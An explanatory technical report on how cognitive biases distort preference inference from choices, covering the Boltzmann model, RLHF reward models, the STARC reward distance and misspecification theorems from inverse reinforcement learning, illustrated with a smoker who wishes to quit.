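# Which cognitive biases break preference inference, and which are harmless

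## What it means to infer preferences from choices

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists do it when they estimate from sales how much buyers value a product, social networks do it when they choose which posts to show, and companies that train language models do it when they ask people which of two answers is better. All of them need an assumption about how wants turn into choices, usually that people pick the better option more often than the worse one and otherwise err at random. But psychologists have documented many errors that consistently go in one direction, called cognitive biases. An observer who ignores a bias can misjudge what someone wants, and the size of the mistake depends a great deal on the bias.

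*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who sees only this person's smoking, and assumes people choose roughly sensibly, will conclude that the person values smoking. The observer will also correctly predict that the person will smoke tomorrow, and so can't detect the error from the record of choices.

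Such people are common. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, estimate from a national survey that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. About 68% of them wanted to quit and 53% had tried within the year, but under 9% had recently succeeded. The share who say they want to quit depends on how they are asked. *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking*, a commentary that draws on a sample of Norwegian smokers, objects that the usual figure of about 70% tends to come from a single question, often with only yes or no as answers. This objection applies less to the failed attempts to quit.

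### Rewards, policies and the human model

A reward function describes what a person wants with numbers. For a single choice, it assigns one number to each option, r(A) and r(B). For a sequence of choices, it assigns each step a number R(s, a, s′), the value of taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. For the smoker, s might be a coffee break, a might be lighting a cigarette, and s′ might be the end of the break with the craving gone.

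A policy describes a person's behaviour without specifying their preferences. It gives the probability of each action in each situation, π(a | s). For example, π(light up | coffee break) = 0.95 describes someone who smokes on 19 out of 20 coffee breaks.

Both belong to a multi-step decision problem, which the technical literature calls a Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, write it as a list of six things:

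(S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ)

S is the set of situations and A the set of actions. The transition function τ gives the chance that an action in one situation leads to each of the others, and μ₀ gives the chance of starting in each situation. R is the reward function. The last item, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight a reward keeps for each step it lies in the future. What the person is after is the discounted total:

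G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now. An illness a hundred steps away is weighted at less than a hundredth of one percent of its full value, compared with 37% when γ = 0.99. The observer's guess about γ therefore strongly affects what they infer about the smoker's preferences. Someone who dreads lung disease but discounts steeply may smoke as much as someone who discounts little and doesn't mind the risk.

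The human model is the assumed rule f that turns a person's reward function R (what they want) into their policy π (how they behave), so that f(R) = π. The observer sees π, assumes f, and infers R. When the task has several steps, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds good behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", so its human model was the simplest possible one, a person who always does what is best according to their own reward function.

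### The Boltzmann model, forwards and backwards

Real people slip, and a single slip contradicts a model on which nobody ever does. The standard repair is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. For two options it comes to this:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows, they almost always choose the better one. In between, they make fewer mistakes when the options differ more in reward. In a multi-step problem, the full value of an action replaces r. This value is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that would follow if the person then chose as well as possible.

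To run the model backwards, solve for the difference in reward, with p as the share of occasions on which the person picks A:

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p))

If β = 1 and someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, the ratio 0.73/0.27 is about 2.7 and its natural logarithm is about 1, so A is worth about 1 unit more than B. A share of 88% implies a difference of about 2 units, and 95% implies about 2.9. If the Boltzmann model is right about smokers, the smoker who lights up on 19 breaks out of 20 therefore values a cigarette about 2.9 units more than going without.

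However many choices the observer collects, they don't determine the zero point or the scale of the rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so choices reveal only the differences between rewards. The inferred size of those differences depends on β. A 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward option implies a gap of one unit at β = 1, but half a unit at β = 2. The observer therefore has to fix either β or the reward scale before interpreting the size of a gap.

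Rohin Shah, who was researching how to learn people's biases, gave a fair defence of the Boltzmann model in an interview with Filan (2020). He argued that a model of human choice has to give every action a decent probability, so that no single observation wrecks the inference, and has to make better actions likelier than worse ones. The Boltzmann model does both and assumes little else. But Shah worried about mistakes that people make every time, which the model can treat only as random errors that happen to recur.

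Suppose the smoker would be 1 unit better off abstaining, and β = 1. The chance of smoking on any one break is then 27%, and the chance of smoking on 19 of 20 breaks is roughly one in five billion. Lowering β makes the choices more random, but even at β = 0, where each choice is a coin toss, the chance of 19 in 20 is only about 2 in 100,000. An observer who trusts the model can therefore sensibly conclude only that the person wants to smoke.

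### Comparisons as data

Training a language model on human judgements uses the same formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit a reward function to these comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, which is the two-option formula above with β set to 1. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes improving a chat model already in public use by training reward models of this type and using their scores to guide reinforcement learning.

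The method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. They assumed that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on its total reward, and compared this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

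Christiano and colleagues also amended the formula to assume a 10% chance that a rater's answer was random, because real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the gap in reward is wide. Under the plain formula, the error rate falls towards zero as the gap widens. The amendment changes the gap inferred from the same choices. If raters prefer one clip 90% of the time, the plain formula gives a gap of 2.2 units and the amended one gives 2.8.

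### Noise, bias, ignorance and taste

A choice that looks wrong to an observer may have any of four different explanations. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on how inverse reinforcement learning fails when its model of the human is wrong, give the example of someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may have picked up the wrong pill, which is random error, or may believe that the drug works, which is ignorance. The person may also like the side effects, in which case the choice reflects an unusual taste and is not a mistake. A bias, which is not on their list, could also explain the choice if the person knows that the drug is useless but keeps taking it because stopping would require a decision.

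Random error disappears when the choice is repeated, because someone who picked up the wrong bottle by accident picks up the right one next time. Errors due to ignorance disappear when the person gets the missing information. A bias persists despite repetition and information, and the person may say afterwards that they wish they had acted otherwise. A taste also persists, but without any such wish, and an observer who infers it from the behaviour has made no error. In practice, people often disagree about whether a behaviour reflects a bias or a taste, and choices alone may not settle the question.

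The Boltzmann model explains choices only by random error and taste, so anything other than noise around the better option has to go into the reward function. This makes ignorance look like taste. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes the person knew this infers that they like walks. Bias looks like taste for the same reason. In their procrastination example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last. For most of that time, more data made the conclusion worse. By the sixth day of waiting, a model that allowed only for random error gave a high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it after all, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, and the model attributed all her behavior to heavy noise.

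Differences in taste can also be mistaken for noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that when annotators disagree about which answer is better, standard training treats their judgements as noisy measurements of one shared truth, even if the annotators want different things.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better choice of β could correct for bias, using a large set of questions designed to trigger biases. They trained a language model on data in which the biased answer beat the correct one in three out of four comparisons. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the trained model gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training. Under the formula, a 75% share for the biased answer implies that it is worth ln(3)/β more than the correct one. This difference is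 positive for every positive β, so changing β changes the size of the wrong preference but never reverses it.

Horter and colleagues raised accuracy to 67.6% by letting β differ between comparisons and lowering it wherever a second language model judged that the chosen answer reflected a bias. The gain was at most one percentage point for the kinds of bias that the second model could barely detect, so the improvement depended on information about the bias. Because the labels were artificial, these figures don't carry over to real annotators.

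### Inverting the wrong model

It is now possible to say exactly what ignoring a bias amounts to. Suppose the person really turns wants into behaviour by a rule g, while the observer assumes a rule f. In the notation of Skalse and Abate, the true reward function R* produces the behaviour g(R*), and the observer settles on a reward function R_h that would produce the same behaviour under the assumed rule:

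f(R_h) = g(R*)

If f and g differ, the human model is misspecified, but it can still fit the person's choices perfectly. The observer has then found a reward function that accounts for everything the person did, but it may not match what the person wants.

Evans and colleagues give an example in which the choice of f decides the ranking. A simulated person goes out to eat three times, twice to a doughnut shop and once to a vegetarian café. On the way to the café, the person takes a long detour that avoids passing the doughnut shop. A model with only random error infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. A model that also allows for temptation only slightly favors the opposite ranking, with a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

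On this account, errors in inference come from the mismatch between f and g, and irrational behaviour does not necessarily make inference harder. *Human Irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that short-sighted planning can make behaviour vary more with the person's reward function, so an observer with the right model of the person learns more from watching them.

### Predicting a person and acting for one

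Whether a wrong reward function does harm depends on its use. It may do none if the aim is to predict or copy the person in the setting where the observations came from. A tobacconist, for example, can decide how much to stock without knowing that the customers would like to quit. Abbeel and Ng (2004) present this as a strength of their method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm learns from demonstrations by an expert at a task such as driving. It may never recover the expert's reward function, but the policy it learns does nearly as well as the expert when measured by that unknown function.

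A theory of someone's preferences can predict their behaviour well and still be a poor guide to acting for them. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work correctly predicts their daily behaviour 99% of the time. But if an assistant relying on that theory found a way to reach the goal without the work, it would have no reason to use it, and might look for more boring work instead, because the theory misses what the person cared about, which appears only in the other 1% of their behaviour.

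Christiano, lead author of the video-clip experiments, argues in an essay on inferring goals that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system imitate that person perfectly, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the system needs an account of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which the human model supplies. Christiano grants that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

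Language-model training uses inferred preferences to act in new settings. Halpern and colleagues describe how the learned reward has to extend from the responses that annotators compared to unrated responses, new prompts and other users. Training then pushes the model towards whatever scores highest. If that push is strong, a small difference in reward between two responses can shift a lot of probability from one to the other, and a seemingly minor error in the reward function becomes a large one in what the model does.

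## How large a reward error is, and what theory guarantees

An inferred reward function is a list of numbers, and so is the true one. Anyone who acts on a person's behalf relies on how the numbers within a list compare with each other. Two lists can be far apart while every comparison comes out the same, so subtracting one from the other is a poor measure of the error.

Suppose a smoker has three options on a coffee break: a cigarette, nothing, or nicotine gum. The smoker's true reward function assigns them values of 0, 1 and 3. One observer infers 0, 2 and 6. Two of these values are double the true ones, but this observer would advise the smoker as well as someone who knew the truth. Another observer infers 0, 2 and 3. Only one value is wrong, but some of this observer's advice would be bad.

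### Three measures that disagree

The distance between two lists of reward parameters is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. It is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 for the observer who doubled everything, and whose advice is perfect, and 1 for the observer who got one number wrong. By this measure, the observer with perfect advice is about three times as far from the truth.

Skalse and Abate point out that multiplying a reward function R by a large positive number can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks any two policies. They also point out that if all of R's values are close to zero, R and −R are almost identical numerically, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

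Comparing policy orderings avoids both problems. A policy ordering ranks mixtures of the three options as well as the options themselves. A smoker who chews gum on two breaks out of three and smokes on the third gets an average true reward of 2, compared with 1 for having nothing on every break. Under the inferred rewards 0, 2 and 3, both policies score 2. An assistant that relied on the inferred rewards would be indifferent between the two policies, although moving the smoker from the mixture to nothing would halve the true reward.

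Regret measures the damage as lost value. Skalse and Abate divide this loss by the gap between the best and worst policies so that it can be compared between people. Switching from the mixture to nothing loses 1 out of a range of 3, or 33%, which is the most that any switch permitted by the inferred rewards can lose. But an assistant free to pick the best policy picks gum under both reward functions and loses nothing. Regret therefore depends on which choices are available, while the ordering covers all of them.

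| True rewards | Inferred rewards | Parameter distance | STARC distance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 6 | 3.16 | 0 | 0% |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 33% |
| 0, 0.001, 0.003 | 0, −0.001, −0.003 | 0.006 | 1 | 100% |

### The STARC distance, step by step

The fourth column comes from *STARC* (2023), by Skalse, Farnik and colleagues. STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, removes every difference between two reward functions that does not affect the policy ordering, then measures what remains.

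Three kinds of change to a reward function preserve its ordering of policies. The first is multiplying it by a positive number. The second is potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps so that the discounted changes cancel. With γ = 0.9, for example, we could add 9 units for entering the break room and subtract 10 for leaving it one step later. Those 10 units are worth 9 at the moment of entering, so a visit is as attractive as before. The third is redistributing reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If asking a colleague for gum works half the time, a reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 2 either way. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

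The calculation first considers all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by shaping and redistribution, and keeps the one that is shortest as a vector. When there is only one situation, as on the coffee break, this means subtracting the average, so 0, 1, 3 becomes −1.33, −0.33, 1.67. It then divides this vector by its length, here 2.16, to remove the scale, which gives −0.62, −0.15, 0.77. Finally, it does the same for the other reward function and halves the distance between the two results. The rewards 0, 2, 3 become −0.77, 0.15, 0.62, and half the distance is 0.19.

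The result ranges from 0, when the orderings are the same, to 1, when they are opposite. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from every other. Lists for two unrelated reward functions are roughly at right angles, so the formula puts them √2/2, or about 0.71, apart. Skalse and Abate give 0.5 as the typical distance in this case too, but this looks like a slip, because 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

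The case for this measure is its link to regret. Write J₁(π) for the expected discounted total of policy π under the true reward function R₁, and let π₂ be any policy that the inferred reward function R₂ ranks at least as high as π₁. Then there is a constant U, the same for all pairs of reward functions, such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

A small STARC distance therefore guarantees a small loss, whichever policies the system switches between. A matching lower bound also holds, so whenever the distance is large, some switch that looks good under the inferred rewards causes a large loss. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC, an older and more widely used distance, has neither property in this strict form. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions that differ only by redistribution can have nearly the maximum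 EPIC distance.

These results hold for one environment and one discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even an observer with the right model of human behaviour has no guarantee once the environment changes. For every true reward function, another reward function produces the same behaviour in the old environment but differs widely from the true one in the new environment.

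### Harmless, distorting, catastrophic

In the rest of this report, ignoring a bias is harmless if the inferred reward function ranks policies in the same order as the true one, which means the STARC distance between them is zero. It is distorting if the order changes, so that some trade-offs are wrong, but optimising the inferred reward still serves the person better than acting with no idea of what they want. It is catastrophic if optimising the inferred reward serves them worse than acting with no idea of what they want.

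A helper who picks one of the three break options at random gives the smoker an average reward of 1.33. A helper who sees the smoker choose cigarettes in 19 of 20 breaks, concludes that the smoker wants them, and supplies them gives a reward of 0. This error is catastrophic because the result is worse than choosing at random. Inferring rewards of 0, 2 and 3 for the options is only distorting. No fixed STARC distance separates catastrophic errors from distorting ones, because the boundary depends on which policies are available. At a distance of 1, however, the policy that is best under the inferred reward is the worst possible under the true reward.

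### When a slightly wrong human model is enough

No model of human choice will ever be perfect, so preference inference is only useful if a nearly right human model leads to a nearly right reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one about whether it does.

In Hong and colleagues' set-up, the observer knows the form of the reward function but not its parameters, θ. In one experiment, θ is the position of a landing pad. The observer chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under the assumed human model. Hong and colleagues measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They acknowledge that the loss from using the inferred reward would be more relevant, but argue that no one can bound this loss without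 knowing where the reward will be used, because there is always some environment where a small error in the parameters causes a large loss.

For the error in the human model they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the person's real probabilities with the model's:

D = Σ π_real(a) · ln(π_real(a) / π_model(a))

The sum runs over the possible actions. D is zero when the two agree. If someone smokes on 95% of breaks, D is 0.017 when the model predicts 90% and 1.06 when it predicts 27%.

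The discouraging theorem applies to tasks where actions vary continuously, like the setting of a dial. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on D, however small, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person stays within the limit on D in every situation, and each observed action was the single most likely one for them to take.

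In their illustration, a dial runs from 0 to 1. A person with θ near 0 likes low settings, and one with θ near 1 likes high settings. One person has θ near 0 but is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose each point in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, this person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. But an observer who sees only one action, the dial at 1, infers that θ is about 1.

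Hong and colleagues themselves doubt that this matters much in practice. The construction places the fixation exactly where the data lie, whereas real biases don't depend on which actions an observer will later record. The data are also unrepresentative, because the person almost never chooses the settings right next to the sliver.

### The linear bound and its condition

The encouraging theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Take the logarithm of the probability of some action and plot it against the reward parameter. The condition requires this curve to bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. If it holds for the person and for the model, then on average over possible data sets

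(reward error)² ≤ (2/c) · D

with D averaged over the situations that the person actually visits. Halving the error of the human model halves the permitted squared error of the reward.

With plenty of data, the true parameters fall short of a perfect fit under the wrong model by exactly D, so the best-fitting parameters can fit better by at most D. If the true parameters are a distance x from the best fit, the curvature condition means their log probability is at least (c/2)x² lower. So (c/2)x² is at most D, which is the bound.

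The curvature c measures how much a choice reveals about the reward. In the two-option Boltzmann model with β = 1, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. When both options are equally likely, c is 0.25 and 2/c is 8. When one option is 5 units better, c is 0.0066 and 2/c is about 300. People who almost always choose the same option reveal little about how much better it is, so even a small mistake in the model can change the estimate a lot.

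When the bias is strong, an inference can satisfy the bound and still get the preference backwards. In the earlier, simpler choice between smoking and abstaining, abstaining is truly 1 unit better, but the person smokes on 95% of breaks. With β = 1, the observer infers that smoking is 2.9 units better, a squared error of about 15.6. If no difference can exceed 3 units, the theorem allows a squared error of up to 47, so this inference is well within the bound.

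Under this condition, Hong and colleagues explain, an action that has become less attractive as the parameter rises must not become attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they also found a simple exception. On a three-by-three grid, the value of moving up from the centre is θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If an observer sees the person move up, low and high values of θ explain the move well and values in between explain it poorly, so the curve has two peaks. Cases like this should be common wherever one action can serve two purposes.

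### What the bound allows for discounting and beliefs

Hong and colleagues worked out D for two particular biases. In the first, the person discounts the future with one factor, γ_real, and the observer assumes another, γ_model. With |A| actions and rewards of at most R_max in size:

D ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ_model − γ_real| / ((1 − γ_model)(1 − γ_real))

In the second, the person has mistaken beliefs about what actions lead to. Let Δ be the largest total difference, over all situations and actions, between the probabilities the person believes in and those the model contains:

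D ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

Both bounds are linear in the size of the bias, but the factors in their denominators can make them too loose to rule anything out. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a real one of 0.98, the bound on D is 8 × 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.02) = 400. But under these assumptions the values of two actions differ by at most 200, so the model never gives any action a probability much below e⁻²⁰¹, and D can't exceed about 201 whatever the person does.

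The bound for mistaken beliefs is also uninformative over long horizons. On a slippery floor where an action fails 30% of the time, a person who puts the risk at 29.5% has Δ = 0.01, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is 800. The formulas are more informative for more impatient people. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 7.3, well under the ceiling of about 21. When the bound is large, the theorem doesn't rule out large errors, but the real errors may still be small. D must also be multiplied by 2/c to give the error in the reward.

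### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than their bounds of what happens in ordinary cases. The first experiments used three grid worlds of 8 by 4 cells. A simulated person could risk getting trapped in lava on the way to a distant goal worth 3, or settle at a nearer waypoint worth 1. On 30% of moves, they slipped in an unintended direction. The observer knew everything except the goal's value, and assumed that the person chose noisily but without bias, with a discount factor of 0.98.

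One simulated person underestimated the risk of slipping and went for the goal too boldly. Another discounted future rewards too steeply and stopped at the waypoint. In all three worlds, a small divergence between person and model came with a small error in the goal's inferred value, and the error rose less than proportionally as the divergence grew. The same mistaken belief led to a larger reward error in one world than in the others, but it also changed the person's behaviour more there. The divergence in behaviour therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the mistaken belief did.

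The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the flight. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push and came down short of the pad. To imitate pilots who were still learning, the researchers stopped the training of others early. The reward error again stayed small when the behaviour was close to the model.

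Finally, 10 people played a version with simplified controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled these flights and trained a program to imitate them, which stood in for the true human model. They gave the observer a series of human models that blended near-perfect piloting with the imitation in varying proportions. The more of the imitation a model contained, the better the observer located the pad. Hong and colleagues found no sign that a small modelling error caused a terrible inference.

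This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Each blend lies on a straight line between perfect piloting and the truth, so moving along it never makes a model better in one respect and worse in another, the way correcting one bias while overlooking a second does. Each task had only one unknown number. In the grid worlds, the waypoint's known value of 1 also fixed the scale, so the problem with R and 2R could not arise. Pooling the 10 players into one imitation also removed any differences between them.

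### Which biases the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate instead allow any reward function and any bias, and look for the exact set of biases that an observer can safely ignore. In their terms, a human model tolerates a bias up to ε if the inferred reward function is always within distance ε of the true one.

For the Boltzmann model and the STARC distance, the answer is a single criterion. The model tolerates a bias up to ε exactly when the biased person behaves like an unbiased Boltzmann chooser with a slightly different reward function. In symbols, if f is the Boltzmann model and g is the rule the person really follows, then

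g(R) = f(t(R))

where t is some change to the reward function that never moves it by more than ε. The reason is simple. An observer who assumes f, and has enough data, recovers t(R) up to changes that don't affect the ordering. The error is then the distance from R to t(R).

The permitted change consists of any steps that preserve the policy ordering, plus one shift that can change it. Skalse and Abate put the largest permitted shift at about 2ε times the size of the standardised reward function before it is scaled to length 1. Their shorter paper had given about ε, but the factor of 2 is needed because the STARC distance includes a halving.

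For any bias, we can therefore calculate which reward function would make an unbiased person act the same way, and how far it is from the true one. Suppose a smoker's true rewards are 0 for a cigarette, 1 for nothing and 3 for gum. If a mild temptation makes the smoker act as though the cigarette had a reward of 0.1, the STARC distance is 0.013, and ignoring the bias does almost no harm. If the smoker instead lights up on 95% of breaks, with β = 1, they act as though the cigarette had a reward of 6. The inferred reward function is then at a distance of 0.85 from the true one, which is not far from a complete reversal.

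If the inferred reward must give exactly the right ordering, the only misspecification the Boltzmann model is robust to is a wrong β, which merely rescales the rewards. The long paper also examines a much weaker requirement, that the inferred reward function have the same best policies as the true one. By this standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to any pattern of mistakes in which every action has some chance of being chosen and the best one is always the most likely, however unevenly the other actions are chosen. This covers many biases, but not those strong enough to make the worse option the usual choice, as in the smoker's case.

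The older assumption that people always choose optimally does worse. Even when it is true, the observer can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. Skalse and Abate show that, except in a trivial two-option problem, no misspecification is safe for this model once the permitted error is small.

### Why no smooth human model survives every small error

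Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward function when the observed policy differs slightly from what the model predicts. Such a difference can arise because the person has a slight bias or because the observer has too little data. A human model is continuous if nearly equal reward functions always lead to nearly equal behaviour, as they do in the Boltzmann model.

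The proof uses the tiny R and its negative. With β = 1, the person chooses A 50.1% of the time if A is worth 0.004 more than B, and 49.9% of the time if it is worth 0.004 less. The two reward functions are at the maximum STARC distance, but a change of 0.2 percentage points in how often the person chooses A is enough to switch the inferred reward function from one to the other.

The result looks less alarming in absolute terms. Someone who chooses A half the time hardly cares which option they get, and giving them the wrong one loses them only 0.004 units. The loss counts as total because regret is the loss divided by the range between the best and worst outcomes, which is also 0.004. Skalse and Abate agree that the example is not too worrying on its own, since few people are that close to indifferent about everything.

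They also show that limiting the observer to reward functions whose numbers have a certain overall size doesn't solve the problem. A person who values two options at 1,000.002 and 999.998 has large rewards but is still almost indifferent, because the size comes from a constant that doesn't affect choice. Setting a minimum on the differences that do affect behaviour would rule out this example. In the long paper, Skalse and Abate say the perturbation theorem is the only negative result that assumptions about the true reward function could remove. Their results on a wrong discount factor and on wrong beliefs about the world don't depend on near-indifference and still hold under such assumptions.

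### How both papers can be right

The theorems are compatible, and the curvature c shows why. When the observer has to infer a separate number for every R(s, a, s′), some changes to those numbers have no effect on behaviour. The log probability of every action is flat in those directions, so c is zero and the bound 2/c is infinite. Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that exactly one set of parameters fits best, because they regard identifiability as a separate problem. That assumption is reasonable when there is a single unknown, such as the position of a landing pad, but false when the observer has to infer everything a person might care about.

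This is one of Skalse and Abate's three objections to the earlier work. They also reject the parameter distance, for the reasons given above, and call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They suggested studying identifiability and reward error together, recommended better distances for future work, and warned that someone who trusts the bound where its condition fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

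They wrote before Skalse and Abate, but their point about their own discouraging theorem applies equally to the later one. If a failure requires a carefully constructed person, we learn little from it about how people usually behave. Skalse and Abate accept that their framework is strict, since a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to destroy a guarantee, and they describe a more forgiving version. If the true reward function lies in some set with, say, 95% probability, and the method also picks its answer from that set, then a guarantee for the set holds with 95% probability. Choosing the set is difficult because it requires knowing beforehand what people are likely to want.

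The criterion g(R) = f(t(R)) is the most useful result in either paper for judging a particular bias, because it turns the bias into a shift in the reward function whose size one can calculate. The experiments are a better guide than any of the theorems to how bad the errors typically are. Neither paper covers the biases psychologists have documented best. Skalse and Abate list hyperbolic discounting and the extra weight people give to losses among the cases still to be analysed.

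### Later work between the two

Recent papers support the view that the pessimistic results depend on how much freedom the reward function has. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (*Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, 2025) considers a system that must choose a policy for a new environment so as to limit its worst possible loss. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, every policy has unlimited loss under some reward function that fits the observed behaviour, so the worst case gives no basis for choosing between policies. The paper therefore restricts the candidate reward functions to a bounded set.

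A second approach keeps the reward function flexible but fixes which of the equivalent versions to report. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) requires the average reward under a reference policy to take a set value in every situation. The error in the recovered reward splits into two parts, one from estimating the person's policy and one from estimating the long-run value of actions. Both are averages over observed behaviour, as in the encouraging theorem of Hong and colleagues. The policy error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, and by further factors that grow when the data cover some situations poorly. The paper's theorem concerns estimation error, so it doesn't show that a biased person's true wants can be recovered.

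The negative theorems suggest that assuming a human model is risky. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward from examples in which the reward is already known.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) come closest to bridging this gap in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights, and they let the observer watch the same person in several environments, such as different road surfaces in a driving simulator. They measure the value lost when a system optimises the inferred reward, in the available environment where that loss is greatest, so they need neither the parameter distance nor a single best-fitting reward function.

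The observer can also improve the curvature by choosing which environments to collect demonstrations in. In any one environment, some changes to the reward don't affect behaviour, but some of those same changes do affect it in a different environment. Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. Villin and colleagues' method first goes through all the environments in turn, then picks whichever is expected to give the most information about what is still uncertain. Under their assumptions, the loss after n rounds is roughly proportional to 1/n, and in their experiments the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

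The main result assumes that the person follows the standard noisy model with a known β. Villin and colleagues extend the guarantees to people who don't, with an added error proportional to how far the person falls short of the best behaviour under that model. Hong and colleagues hoped for guarantees that weaken gradually like this, and the extension doesn't need strong log-concavity. The added error is small for mild biases but large for someone who smokes on 19 breaks out of 20 while wishing to stop, and watching that person in more environments does not remove it.

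## Random mistakes and errors that many people share

By Skalse and Abate's criterion, how harmful it is to ignore a bias depends on how doing so changes the inferred reward function. The mildest change multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which happens when the observer gets β wrong.

### A wrong β changes only the scale

The Boltzmann model uses β and the rewards only as a product, so an observer who assumes half the real β infers gaps twice as large as the real ones. The same holds for tasks with several steps, because doubling every reward also doubles the full value of every action. Apart from changes that don't affect the policy ordering, an observer with enough data recovers

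R_inferred = (β_real / β_assumed) · R_true

Both values of β are positive, so no two policies change places, and the STARC distance is zero.

A wrong β is the only misspecification with this guarantee. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves this while letting β vary with the reward function, so people who want different things may also differ in how reliably they choose. But each person's β must be the same in every situation.

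The scale does matter when an assistant serves several people at once. Suppose two flatmates disagree about the heating, and each would gain 1 unit from getting their way. One chooses with β = 3 and the other with β = 1. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both ranks each flatmate's options correctly, but infers a gain of 3 units for the first and 1 for the second. An assistant that adds up these rewards will always side with the first flatmate, whose choices are more consistent.

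### Noise that varies with the subject

The same problem can arise within one person. Suppose someone's choices have β = 3 for money, because amounts of money are easy to compare, and β = 1 for health. They are offered one good of each kind, each worth 1 unit more to them than going without it. They accept the money good 95% of the time and the health good 73% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both infers values of 3 and 1. Assuming any other single β would change both numbers but keep the ratio of 3 to 1.

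Whether an assistant with these inferred rewards makes mistakes depends on what it has to decide. If the two offers come separately, it accepts both goods and makes no mistakes. If it has to trade one for the other, it will give up a certain health good to raise the chance of the money good by slightly more than a third, so the person loses 0.67 units out of a possible 2. If it has to choose between one money good and two health goods, it takes the money, and the person would have done better on average with a coin toss.

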